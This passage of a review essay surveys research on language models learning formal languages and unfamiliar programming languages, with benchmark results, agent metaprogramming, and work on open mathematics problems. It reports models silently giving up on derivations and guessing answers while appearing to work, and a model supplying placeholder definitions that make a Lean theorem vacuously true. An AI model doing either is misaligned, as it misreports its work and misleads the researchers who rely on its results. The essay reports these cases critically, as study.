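| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Random letters, or always the same mark | 53.3 | 68.9 |

Every language model did worse than a 4-gram model on both tasks. Cost limited the tests of GPT-5, Claude and GPT-4o to 30 automata each, so their ranking is uncertain, but the 4-gram model's lead over them is statistically significant. Larger models did not do much better than smaller ones. On the marked strings, the small Qwen model beat GPT-5, perhaps because matching recent symbols works well there and training for conversation makes a model less likely to do it.

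Scores improved when the prompt explained the structure. GPT-5's score rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, matching exhaustive search, when it was told that a three-state automaton had produced the marks and was allowed to reason. Another prompt avoided technical terms and described a house whose rooms have red or green walls and portals to other rooms. o3-mini reached 92.4% with that description. These hints helped much less with completing strings. GPT-5 scored 87.5% with the house description and 66.0% with the technical one, both below the 4-gram model.

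Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned models of particular languages and not "a general theory of language". This conclusion is too strong for the marked strings. The exhaustive search succeeds because its programmers told it to look for three-state machines, and GPT-5 did equally well when given the same information. Without that information, GPT-5 lacked a good guess about the kind of rule. The conclusion is better supported for unmarked strings, where each example gives only one fact about the machine and GPT-5 did much worse than the evidence allowed, even with a correct description.

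### Familiar patterns and familiar tokens

A model can know an idea and still fail to recognise it in a formal language. One of the languages that Gupta and colleagues studied in detail, using the story of the house, consists of strings whose letters add up to a multiple of three. They read 60 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written explanations and found none that identified the addition, although any current model can add. Claude usually noticed that an a changes nothing, and often that b or c turns an accepting mark into a rejecting one. These two rules settle five of the nine cases. Claude looked for patterns that repeat every two steps more often than for ones that repeat every three, even though it knew the house had three rooms.

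Familiarity matters more when a model has to construct an automaton itself. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested models on constructing automata for given languages, using 90 publicly available exercises and 180 new ones. The models answered every factual question about automata correctly and solved 84–90% of the public exercises, but with a direct prompt they solved only 21–59% of the new ones. Memorisation probably explains a good part of this gap, though the new exercises may also have been harder. A model's score on textbook problems is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles an invented language.

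The choice of symbols can matter more than the rules. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses context-free grammars whose rules have probabilities. In one grammar, the start symbol becomes A19, which becomes either A18 A16 or A16 A18 A17 with equal probability. Further rules expand these symbols until only digits remain. For example, A10 becomes 31 or 123. A string's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices that produced it, so one example that took 23 equally likely two-way choices has a probability of 0.5²³.

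Ghosh and colleagues combined two grammars with three sets of symbols: digits, Latin letters and tokens that models had barely seen in training. Changing the symbols affected in-context learning in Qwen 2.5 7B more than changing the grammar did. The model did worst on the rare tokens, although the rules were the same. How a string divides into tokens can also affect performance. When Gupta and colleagues put commas between the letters to make the division uniform, accuracy at completing strings fell.

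This makes invented languages a less clean test of reasoning. Unfamiliar symbols prevent a model from recalling the answer, but they can also make the examples harder for it to process. A low score might reflect weak reasoning or difficulty with the symbols. Testing the same rules with several alphabets would separate the two.

### Large rule systems and written reasoning

A model that has found the rules still has to apply them. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately by putting a whole grammar in the prompt and asking whether a given string belonged to the language. It used 200 randomly generated context-free grammars with up to 500 rules that combine symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best of the eight models, with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini at 63.4% and o4-mini at 59.2%. The full GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%, and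 three small open models were at chance.

The models usually understood the task. Given a five-symbol string, GPT-4.1 mini tried each place where the string could split in two, applied one rule three times in a row and found a complete derivation. Accuracy dropped quickly as strings grew longer, with the steepest fall between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. With nearly 500 combining rules, all eight models scored at or below chance.

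The reason seems to be the amount of work required. Standard parsing methods take time proportional to G · ℓ³, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string, so a string ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much work. As the strings got longer, the models' reasoning grew at first, peaked at roughly a tenth of the permitted tokens, and then shrank.

Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models, and found that at about the same point, all three shifted from deriving strings to guessing. *RELIC* calls this shift "quiet quitting". One response rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but its length followed the same pattern, so these models probably shift in a similar way.

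Some of this guessing was unavoidable, because with 500 rules and 50 symbols, G · ℓ³ is 62.5 million steps, far more than a model can write out. That doesn't explain why the models stopped with most of their allowance unused. The test was also fairly lenient, because the incorrect strings were random sequences rather than near misses. For research assistance, the silent change of method may matter more than the errors themselves, because it is easier to work with an assistant that says a calculation is too long than with one that makes up the result.

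Written reasoning doesn't always help, even on small problems. When Gupta and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning without explaining the structure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on marked strings fell from 86.9% to 74.2%, while GPT-5's stayed at 83.6%. Reasoning is useful once a model has a sensible kind of rule to look for, but before then it can lead the model away from a decent guess based on recent symbols.

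*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of languages. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them, from the fixed memory of finite automata to the unlimited memory of Turing machines. Models had to follow the rules of these machines and report details such as the number of steps and the final state. The best of 12 models, o3, got every part right in 27.8% of the 115 tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 20.0%. Accuracy fell sharply as inputs became longer.

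Dong and colleagues describe a steady decline in scores from simple to complex languages, but GPT-5 solved 21.7% of the tasks in the most complex class and only 6.9% in one of the simpler classes. The example task they print has two different instructions for the same state and letter, and the solver must work out from short comments which one applies. If other tasks are like this, some of the errors come from ambiguous questions. Their finding that scores fall as inputs get longer is more convincing, and it agrees with *RELIC*.

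### Whether this counts as learning

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, takes up the question directly. The definition comes from a branch of computer science called learning theory. A learner f sees examples drawn from a distribution P, and then faces a new set of examples E drawn from a distribution Q. It has learned the task if

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

so that its error is probably small, and this has to hold for any choice of P and Q. Nothing in the definition requires the weights to change. In-context learning can therefore count as learning in the mathematical sense, and the remaining question is how well it works.

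To find out, de Wynter tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt and about 1.9 million predictions per model. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had really learned a task could score at most 95%. These were the average scores across models with the best prompt for each task:

| Task | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Does the string contain abcabb? | 94 |
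| Does a binary string have an even number of zeros? | 80 |
| Does a series of operations on a stack give the stated result? | 73 |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61 |
| What balance remains after a series of purchases? | 16 |

Accuracy generally rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100. Replacing the instructions with random words made little difference once there were enough examples. Accuracy fell when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy could also differ widely between similar tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, "albeit not a robust one".

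The experiments support the first half of that verdict better than the second. A model that does almost as well with nonsense instructions must be getting the task from the examples. The evidence on robustness is harder to judge because the standard is stricter than the usual definition of learning, which requires only a small error on new data from the same distribution as the examples. Conventional methods such as decision trees beat the models' best average in three of the five tasks on which both were tested, but they could train on 2,000 examples, while the prompts held at most 100. They also did worse on shifted data in every task except the one about an even number of zeros, so by the strict standard many decision trees would not count as learning either.

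The comparison with fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning trains an existing model's weights further on new examples, so no one disputes that it is learning. Ghosh and colleagues gave the same strings to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, either as fine-tuning data or in the context window. They checked whether each model assigned higher probability to correct strings than to strings with one token added, removed or replaced. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a random correct string ranks above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

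After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in context, the most that some models could fit, average scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. When both methods used the same number of strings, most models still did better with fine-tuning, although a few came close in context. Ghosh and colleagues then changed the grammar one rule at a time. With either method, the models coped with one changed rule but did poorly when more rules changed, and fine-tuning had no advantage.

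Fine-tuning therefore gave the models a better grasp of the language in the examples than in-context learning did, but not of related languages. If failure on altered languages showed that in-context learning isn't learning, it would show the same about fine-tuning. The results suggest that both kinds of learning are narrow, which is a problem both for sceptics who see fixed weights as the main obstacle and for optimists who expect retraining to remove it. The models were small, though, and had no chance to reason in writing.

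### People without paper, and models with programs

Defenders of the models point out that people would also struggle to do many of these tasks in their heads. Few people could check a 50-symbol string against hundreds of rules without paper. This is a fair defense of models that must answer at once. It is less convincing for *RELIC*, where models had room to write and left most of it unused, although a person might well lose patience too. Gupta and colleagues and Petty and colleagues compare models with algorithms, not people, so we can't tell from their scores whether models do worse than people.

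A better reply is that a model could write a program, which removes most of the difficulty once the rules are known. The programs that Dong and colleagues used to solve their tasks ran in less than a thousandth of a second, while o3 took between 20 and 77 seconds on average, depending on the class of language, and was usually wrong. Textbooks cover parsing algorithms, and a model that can write one in Python has little reason to apply hundreds of rules by hand. This argument does not extend to writing programs in a language that is itself unfamiliar.

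Programs help less when the rules are unknown. A short program can check all 78,786 three-state machines, but someone has to decide that three-state machines are worth checking. Trying every machine also quickly becomes impossible as the machines get larger, since one with ten states and three letters can be set up in about 10³³ ways.

Learners can overcome this if they can ask questions. *Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed how to learn regular languages by asking whether particular strings belong and getting counterexamples to wrong guesses. The paper still describes language models as having limited ability to learn grammars from sample programs. *Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars* (2025) tested several methods of recovering the grammars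 of real languages, including C and Lua. The language model did worst, but it had only one sample program and no feedback, and feedback could have helped it considerably.

In most of the experiments above, as in that comparison, the model gets a fixed set of examples and can't test a guess. Researchers usually can. A scientist who suspects that only the number of b's matters can try a string that could prove the guess wrong. The low scores are therefore better evidence about how well models learn from examples alone than about how well an agent with a computer would find a rule.

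These results are also getting old. The newest OpenAI model that Gupta and colleagues and Dong and colleagues tested is GPT-5, from August 2025, and Petty and colleagues ran their OpenAI models in April and May 2025. de Wynter left out reasoning models and expected them to do better. Scores for applying known rules have probably risen a lot since then, given that GPT-6 now solves famous mathematical problems.

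Some older results were out of date by the time GPT-5 was released. On marked strings, when given the same description of the automaton and allowed to reason, GPT-4o scored 67.8%, o3-mini 86.1% and GPT-5 96.7%. But with examples alone, GPT-5 scored 83.6% and GPT-4o 83.7%. In the fifteen months between those two models, OpenAI's systems got much better at finding a rule when told what kind it was, but didn't improve at guessing the kind themselves.

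## Using and extending an unfamiliar language from its manual

An in-house data format or a proof system usually comes with a manual, and often with a program that runs the code and reports errors, so researchers seldom have to work out a language from strings alone. A model that has the manual doesn't have to guess what kind of rule to look for, which was GPT-5's main difficulty with marked strings. It still has to apply the rules without confusing them with similar rules it already knows. For research, it may also have to add definitions that the manual lacks.

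In the first half of 2026, models that could only write an answer did very badly on some of these tasks. Agents that could run code did far better, and the strongest often avoided writing in the unfamiliar language at all.

### GPT-4 and an unpublished system

Two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, vom Scheidt gave the model a concise description of an unpublished formal system (*Experimental results from applying GPT-4 to an unpublished formal language*, 2023). GPT-4 wrote function and type definitions, proved simple theorems and checked user-supplied proofs, completing every task. According to vom Scheidt, it also invented helpful new syntax and semantics.

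One success is enough to refute the claim that a language model can't use a formal system absent from its training data. But a trial by one author, with no control, doesn't give a reliable success rate or show how much GPT-4 took from the description. New formal systems usually borrow from old ones, and vom Scheidt noted that GPT-4 knew the field well, so it may have filled in much of the system from memory. Setting the same tasks without the description, or changing a rule so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, would help show how much it relied on the description. Later researchers have done both, with other languages and newer models.

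### Five deliberately awkward languages

Programmers sometimes invent "esoteric" languages as puzzles or jokes. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models the same 80 short problems in five of these languages and, for comparison, in Python and JavaScript. The problems range from printing a greeting to counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. A program passed only if its output was exactly right in all six tests.

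The most familiar of the five is Brainfuck, which has eight one-character commands. A program works on a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The fragment `[->+<]` adds one cell to the next:

- The brackets repeat what is between them until the current cell is zero.
- `-` subtracts one from the current cell.
- `>` moves the pointer one cell to the right, and `+` adds one there.
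- `<` moves the pointer back.

If the two cells start at 3 and 4, they hold 2 and 5 after one pass, 1 and 6 after two, and 0 and 7 after three, when the loop stops.

This is still far from a program that adds two numbers someone types in, which takes one line in Python. The fragment erases the first number, so a program that needs it later has to copy it first, with `[->+>+<<]>>[-<<+>>]`. Input arrives as character codes, so the digit 5 arrives as 53. The tests include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25, but a cell can't hold large or negative numbers, so the program has to store each digit separately, carry tens and keep track of signs.

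The other languages are awkward in different ways. Befunge-98 programs lie on a grid, and execution can turn in any of four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has functions but no variables. Shakespeare programs look like plays in which each adjective doubles a noun's value, so "a cat" is 1 and "a big big cat" is 4.

GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The five models that Sharma and Chopra tested scored between 0 and 11.2% in the esoteric languages, and every problem they solved there was among the 20 easiest. Sharma and Chopra report that adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the increase calculated from their published scores is about 0.3. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance. Examples can help more when a new language resembles a familiar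 one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier experiment in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

The mistakes differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid code, but much of it computed the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its programs failed before they could start.

### What the low scores measure

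Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse to unfamiliarity. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, they counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. But the rare languages are also hard to use, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of rarity and difficulty. Brainfuck is over twenty times as common as Befunge-98 by this count, yet the best score in Befunge-98 was nearly twice as high. Befunge-98 has commands for reading and printing whole numbers, which probably matters more than how often a model has seen the language.

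The models had enough information in principle, since the prompt included the full documentation that one of the two researchers used to write working solutions to most of the problems. But that researcher could run programs while working, whereas the models in the basic test had one attempt and no interpreter. In the most generous version, the models got up to five rounds of feedback showing each test's input, expected output and actual output. Sharma and Chopra report no scores for ordinary programmers, who might also do badly in Brainfuck under these conditions.

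A response could contain at most 32,000 tokens, and a program that later solved the addition problem in Brainfuck was 24,500 characters long. A model that wrote such a program by hand could use up much of the token limit and would have thousands of chances to misplace a symbol.

The zero scores in Whitespace are especially doubtful. The language ignores visible characters, as Sharma and Chopra note, but their interpreter rejected programs that contained any. They also write that the examples did not reveal answers to test problems, yet the three they list for Whitespace are all problems from the test. A model that copied those answers would have scored 3.8%, but every model scored zero. Sharma and Chopra did check that models can reproduce a correct Whitespace program and that stricter instructions didn't help, but part of the failure may still have come from how the experiment handled the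 output.

### Agents that wrote compilers

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) repeated the test with agents, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session, could run code as often as it liked, and kept its files from one problem to the next. It had three official submissions per problem and learned only how many hidden tests each submission passed.

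Both experiments included GPT-5.4 at the same high reasoning setting, so its scores show how much depends on the set-up. They are percentages of problems solved:

| Language | Manual only | Up to five rounds of feedback | Agent with files and an interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

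Agents did much worse in an earlier trial. The EsoLang-Bench website reports that OpenAI's programming agent Codex scored 13.8% on Brainfuck, which was then the best score in any of the languages. GPT-5.4 also ran inside Codex in June, so the difference must come from either the newer model or the more generous session.

The strongest agents succeeded in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 mostly by metaprogramming, or writing a program that writes another program. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand. For the addition problem, it wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, though nothing in the instructions had suggested doing so. In Python, it could name memory cells and have the computer count the arrows needed to move between them. The generated program was 24,500 characters long and passed every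 test.

To test how much the method mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the agents to write Brainfuck directly and removed their command-line access. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python ones, with 55 to 79 problems solved. Losing the command line may have hurt the agents in other ways, so the drop may somewhat exaggerate the value of generators. GPT-5.4 still solved almost six times as many problems as the five it had solved with feedback in the first experiment, so longer practice with an interpreter helped a good deal even when the agent had to write every symbol itself.

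In an online summary, Sharma and colleagues add that forbidding generators barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare, although Opus had chosen to build one for Whitespace before attempting the first problem.

The agents had to learn exactly what every Brainfuck command does, because a generator doesn't work otherwise, and they found and corrected their misunderstandings by testing. Neither could write Brainfuck well by hand, so there is some truth to the objection that they only found a way to keep using Python, though human programmers also write compilers so that they don't have to write machine code. The more serious limitation is that the method needs a familiar language that can express the task and a quick way to test the result, and a mathematician's new notation may come with neither.

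Other agents behave similarly with less exotic languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, a study of five models writing Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, found that agents work around languages they know less well by first drafting a solution in Python, and that they repeatedly submit code in those languages that doesn't compile.

This skill varies much more between models than ordinary programming scores do. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects, all six agents that Sharma and colleagues tested scored within 6.6 points of one another. Across the four esoteric languages, their average scores ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4, with Opus 4.6 at 86.9%. The weaker agents did poorly even with unlimited use of the interpreter. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost nothing in Brainfuck or Befunge-98, whether it could run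 its code three times per problem or without limit.

### An ordinary language that was new

Brainfuck dates from 1993, so the models had certainly seen descriptions of it. Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024, is a better test of learning something new. It is also designed for practical use, so it lacks most of Brainfuck's deliberate awkwardness.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, gave models the official Cangjie documentation and a way to run code, but no collection of programs to copy from. For each problem, the agent could do the following, for at most 15 turns:

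1. View the table of contents and open a section.
2. Search the whole manual by meaning, which helps when the agent doesn't know Cangjie's name for something.
3. Look up a particular type of data.
4. Run a fragment of code to check whether it had understood a rule.
5. Submit a full solution to some public tests, and revise it if it failed.

A separate set of private tests decided the score. The table shows the percentage of 155 programming problems solved.

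| Model | No manual | Repeated searches of the manual | Manual and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 47 | 63 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 53 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 66 | 82 |

The models in the middle column had only documentation and couldn't run code, yet they solved about half or more of the problems. Under comparable conditions, no model exceeded 9% in the esoteric languages. The comparison is rough because the problems differed, but it suggests that much of the failure in *EsoLang-Bench* came from the languages being awkward, not just rare.

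Running code still made a clear difference. When Shen and colleagues removed the tools for running and testing programs, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 74% to 54%. It fell by the same amount without the search tool. With all the tools available, most failures had to do with the language, since about 19% of Qwen3-Max's final programs didn't compile and only 7% compiled but gave wrong answers.

The problems came from HumanEval, an old and widely published set of Python exercises, so the models probably knew how to solve them and only had to express the solutions in Cangjie. Sonnet 4.5 scored 45% without the manual, so it already knew some Cangjie or could guess a lot from similar languages. These results are good evidence that agents can pick up a conventional language in minutes, but weaker evidence that they can learn a formalism built on unfamiliar ideas.

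Shen and colleagues also report that their agent beat models trained specifically on Cangjie. The trained model they used for comparison on this task reached 35%, but it had only 6.7 billion weights, far fewer than the agents' models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a leading model would do after the same training.

### Training a small model on a physics language

Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training. FORM is a language from 1984 that particle physicists use for algebra with millions or billions of terms. Without documentation, none of the large models wrote a program that ran for any of the 100 tasks.

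Habits from other languages are often wrong in FORM. The statement `Local F = F + ...` redefines F, though a programmer would expect it to add to F. Inside a loop, the program also needs a separate sorting command before the next round, not just the one line a programmer would expect. FORM has no built-in function for derivatives, so a physicist has to describe differentiation as a set of replacement rules.

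Chargeishvili had a large model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, write about 10,000 candidate programs, ran them through FORM and discarded those that failed. Another model checked whether the rest did what the instructions required. Together with other material, this process produced 4,633 training examples. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, took about 35 minutes on one graphics chip and lowered its scores on two general tests by at most 2.6 points.

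The small model then gave the exact answer in 97.7% of 664 fully specified tasks. On the 100 more open tasks, 83% of its programs ran. It beat every large model on both sets, even though those models were given the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide. But a program can run and still be wrong, and on the 89 open tasks with a single correct output, the small model got 18.0% right and the best large model 5.6%. On two smaller and harder sets, the difference between the small model and the large ones was not statistically significant.

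This is reasonable evidence that a little training can help a lot when a program can check the examples, but it isn't a fair test of whether training works better than reading. Six thousand characters is only a few pages, and each model had one attempt and couldn't run its code, although running code had helped so much with Cangjie. The comparison also left out the leading closed models. The large models' role in producing the training data may be the more interesting result. DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored zero without documentation on the open tasks, but its successful attempts could be identified using FORM, and a much smaller model could learn from them.

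### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Changing the rules of a familiar language is one of the two controls that vom Scheidt's trial lacked. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a small version of C in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They wrote its semantics as formal rules, put them in the prompt, and had 11 models work out what programs would do.

One of the ordinary rules can be read as follows: if v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then the expression v₁ + v₂ becomes v₃. This looks empty, but the first plus sign refers to arithmetic and the second is only a symbol in the program. In one altered version, Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the condition to v₃ = v₁ − v₂, so that the plus sign subtracts. They also swapped multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", and "equal" with "not equal". Suppose x is 7 and the program says

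`if (x < 3) { y = x + 2; }`

Normally nothing happens, because 7 is not less than 3. Under the altered rules the condition is true and y becomes 5.

Another version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in training data. These symbols have no usual meaning in programs, so a model must rely on the rules.

With the ordinary rules, the best models predicted a program's final result up to 90% of the time. Accuracy dropped by as much as 40–60 points as the meanings changed and the programs grew more complex. Models did worse still when they had to write out every step and every rule they applied. Only a few scored above zero, and the best reached 35%.

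Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often follow their habits instead of the rules they are given. The swapped symbols test this well, but the size of the drop is harder to interpret because it also reflects longer, more complex programs. A typical program takes about 20 steps to execute in their simplest set and about 190 in the hardest. Habit also can't explain mistakes with the Caucasian Albanian letters, which more likely come from the difficulty of keeping track of many new rules. The letters also roughly doubled the number of tokens in the longest programs.

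An agent could avoid most of this by writing a short program that applies the new rules, as with the large grammars in *RELIC*, but it would first have to notice that the usual reading of a symbol is wrong. New formalisms often reuse old symbols, as FORM does. A model that reads a plus sign in the usual way may produce a plausible result with no error message.

### Long manuals with many requirements

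Real documentation is often long, and a correct answer may depend on a dozen details scattered through it. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts prepare 500 sets of documents containing invented or obscure knowledge, with 1,899 tasks based on them. The documents describe, for example, a new programming language, a mathematical formalism, the laws of a fictional country or the control system of a drone fleet. The material for a task averages about 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000.

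Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, the success rate was below 1%, which shows that the models' successes depended on what they had just read. The 2023 trial also lacked this control.

The low scores partly reflect strict grading, since a model must meet every criterion to pass a task and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 17% of tasks (0.9^16.6 ≈ 0.17). A model that scores 17% may therefore still get most details right. Such a model would be more useful to a researcher who wants a first draft than to one who wants a program or a proof, where one wrong detail can invalidate the result.

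Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from ignoring something in the documents. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements in *CL-bench* to their sources. It found 95.5% of them in the task or the documents, usually stated explicitly, and only 0.4% that a reader couldn't have derived. It also tested twelve published methods for making better use of a long text, and they did little better than giving the model everything at once.

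GPT-5.1 is older than GPT-5.4, and the models in *CL-bench* had no interpreter to expose mistakes such as misreading a paragraph of an invented legal code. An agent that overlooks a rule of Brainfuck or Cangjie, by contrast, soon sees its program fail.

### Adding to a language

Shen and colleagues' agent began every Cangjie problem with an empty history, so it had to look up the same things again and again. People who work in a language for weeks build up a stock of shortcuts. Library learning aims to do this automatically, and typically works as follows:

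1. The system solves a number of problems.
2. It looks for a piece of code that recurs in the solutions.
3. It gives the piece a name, and turns the details that vary into parameters. In Brainfuck, `[->+<]` moves a number one cell to the right and `[->>+<<]` moves it two, so a function move(from, to) can cover both by working out the number of arrows.
4. It tests the function and rewrites the old solutions with it.
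5. It treats the function as a single step from then on, and can build further functions out of it.

The gain comes from shorter solutions. Writing `[->+<]` twice takes twelve Brainfuck commands, and there are about 69 billion possible strings of that length (8¹²). If that fragment becomes a ninth command, the same program takes two commands, and there are only 81 possible strings (9²). Shorter programs also help a language model, even though it doesn't search blindly, because it has fewer steps to get wrong.

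A function also takes effort to write, check and find again later. If it takes d characters to define and saves s characters per use, it makes the code shorter overall only after more than d/s uses. A 400-character function that saves 50 characters per use breaks even at eight uses. A library whose functions each solve only one problem makes the code longer than writing out the solutions directly.

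### Whether agents reuse what they build

Opus 4.6's Brainfuck generator became a library of this kind, although the agent wrote general functions as soon as the first hard problem required them, not after a pattern had recurred. The generator has functions for copying and subtracting numbers, reserving memory cells, storing decimal digits and branching. Opus wrote it between its first and second submissions on the addition problem and used it for the rest of the session, starting with multiplication and a test for even numbers.

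It also combined functions. In another session, with looser rules that let it skip problems and return to them, Opus needed the least common multiple of two numbers. It already had code for multiplication and for the greatest common divisor (GCD), so it planned to compute

LCM(a, b) = a / GCD(a, b) × b

which for 12 and 18 gives 12 / 6 × 18 = 36. Its arrangement of memory cells soon became unmanageable, and it switched to a simpler way of dividing. Later in that session it solved several very hard problems that it had failed earlier. Sharma and colleagues credit the larger library, though a second attempt might have helped in any case.

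The best evidence that the functions were reusable comes from giving them to other agents. Sharma and colleagues turned the strong agents' methods into written advice and into a small library of general functions that contained no solutions to the test problems. The figures are the number of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | On its own | With written advice | With advice and the library |
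|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With the library, Sonnet did as well as Opus had done alone. Advice to write a generator, build reusable parts and test them had made no difference. This supports Patel's doubts about written notes, but it also shows that working code can pass on a skill when a description doesn't. Haiku's result shows that the recipient still needs some ability to put the parts together.

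These sessions were unusually favourable to reuse. All 80 problems were in one language, and most involved reading, changing and printing numbers or text. A research project may need a different tool every week, and then fewer functions would be worth the effort. Sharma and colleagues also count a helper file as reusable if the agent copied or modified it for a later problem, a looser standard than calling the same function unchanged.

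### New notation and new concepts

The generators come close to being newly designed languages, because in each case the agent decided which operations its language should have and gave each one an exact meaning. For Whitespace, Opus wrote an 84-line program that translates readable commands such as push, add and jump into spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write its Brainfuck generators in Python, JavaScript and Rust, and it designed much the same set of operations each time.

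All of these operations are abbreviations, like a @@ b for a @ (a @ b). Logicians call such definitions eliminable, because you can replace every use with the longer expression it stands for. A generator does this when it prints plain Brainfuck. Eliminable definitions can make work much easier, but they don't let a language express anything new. Research sometimes requires more than abbreviations, such as a new axiom or a measure of something nobody had measured. The new semantics that vom Scheidt credits to GPT-4 may have gone beyond abbreviation, but a single trial from 2023 is weak evidence.

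Even an eliminable definition can be hard to get right when it has to capture an existing idea. Mathematicians who use Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, must define every concept in a theorem before they can state the theorem. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how to detect theorems that duplicate earlier work, compared how well four models translated five statements into Lean, without proving them. Each statement came from a different withdrawn mathematics article.

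| Model | Statements translated successfully |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-max | 5 of 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 of 5 |

Five statements are too few to rank the models, and Qwen 3.7-max did less well when the study went on to ten articles, succeeding with seven. The type of failure is more informative. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes supplied a placeholder instead of a definition. For example, a theorem might state that every "tame" function has a maximum. If a model defines "tame" so that no function qualifies, the theorem is true only because there are no tame functions, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

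Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, but it cannot check whether the definitions match what the mathematician meant. *Beyond Correctness* uses a filter for trivial statements, which catches the crudest placeholders, but a definition can pass that filter and still describe the wrong functions.

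## Help with problems nobody has solved

Famous open problems don't present this difficulty, because mathematicians have already agreed on what their terms mean and that they are worth solving. AI agents solved several such problems in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, *TheoPhysEval*, 2026). Two other results are more useful for judging what models contribute, because the mathematicians involved recorded who did what.

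### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Three points can form three such pairs, as an equilateral triangle, and four points can form five. For large n, Erdős used a square grid and shrank it until a distance that occurs often became one unit. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point has 12 neighbours at distance 5, four straight along the grid lines and eight reached by going 3 one way and 4 the other. Dividing all distances by 5 gives nearly 6n unit pairs. Larger grids contain distances that occur more often, and the best choices give about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant.

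The exponent in that formula creeps down towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, so that for any fixed ε above 0 the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+ε). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. For some fixed ε it constructed ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) unit pairs. The construction works roughly as follows:

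1. Write the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. A step of length one is then a number of absolute value 1, such as 3/5 + (4/5)i. Each number of this kind gives a direction in which many points can have a partner one unit away.
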